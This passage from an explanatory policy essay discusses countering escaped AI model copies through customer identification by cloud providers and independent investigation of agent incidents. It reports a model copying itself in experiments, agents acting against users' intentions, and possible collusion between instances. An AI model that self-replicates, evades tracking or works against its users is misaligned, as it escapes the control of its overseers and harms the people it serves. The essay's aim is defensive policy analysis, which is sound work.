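An escaped copy needs hardware to run on. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks identify people who open accounts. This would make it harder for copies of the largest models to rent hardware under a false name, and would give investigators customer records to start from.

The main objection concerns privacy. Suppose 10 out of roughly 100,000 large customers are unauthorised copies, and a check flags 9 of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate customers. Investigators would have about 1,009 customers to examine, and fewer than one in a hundred would be a copy. The rest would be companies and universities with confidential work to protect. Recording only who rents the hardware, and requiring a court order to see what they run on it, would reduce the intrusion but slow the search.

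Enforcement would also be uneven, because copies could rent hardware in countries without such rules. A reporting threshold low enough to catch small models would also cover an enormous number of ordinary customers. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the Palisade experiments, runs on a single GPU. Tracking is therefore most useful for the largest models, and it will become less useful if small models catch up.

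### Independent investigation of incidents

Investigations can help developers avoid further incidents, though they can't prevent the first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log all serious misbehaviour by their agents and have outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR's earlier risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so investigating every case in depth would be impractical.

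METR wants investigators to find out what drove the behaviour, whether instances colluded, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fix addresses the cause. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. The investigation of the July incident largely left it to OpenAI to examine the role of training.

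A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to METR, and the company may have replaced the model by then. A shorter first report would give the public and other developers the basic facts sooner. Transcripts and training data may contain trade secrets or personal information, so companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what investigators publish. Tighter control of weights need not hinder outside investigators, because they can run a model on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

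Companies can refuse a voluntary investigation or set its terms, as OpenAI did when it chose which dates the investigators could examine. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove that choice, but only for records the company holds. If an unauthorised copy had been running on a stranger's hardware, its transcripts might no longer exist. Investigators would then have only what the hosting company had kept, and the privacy rules that protect its honest customers would limit how much it could keep.
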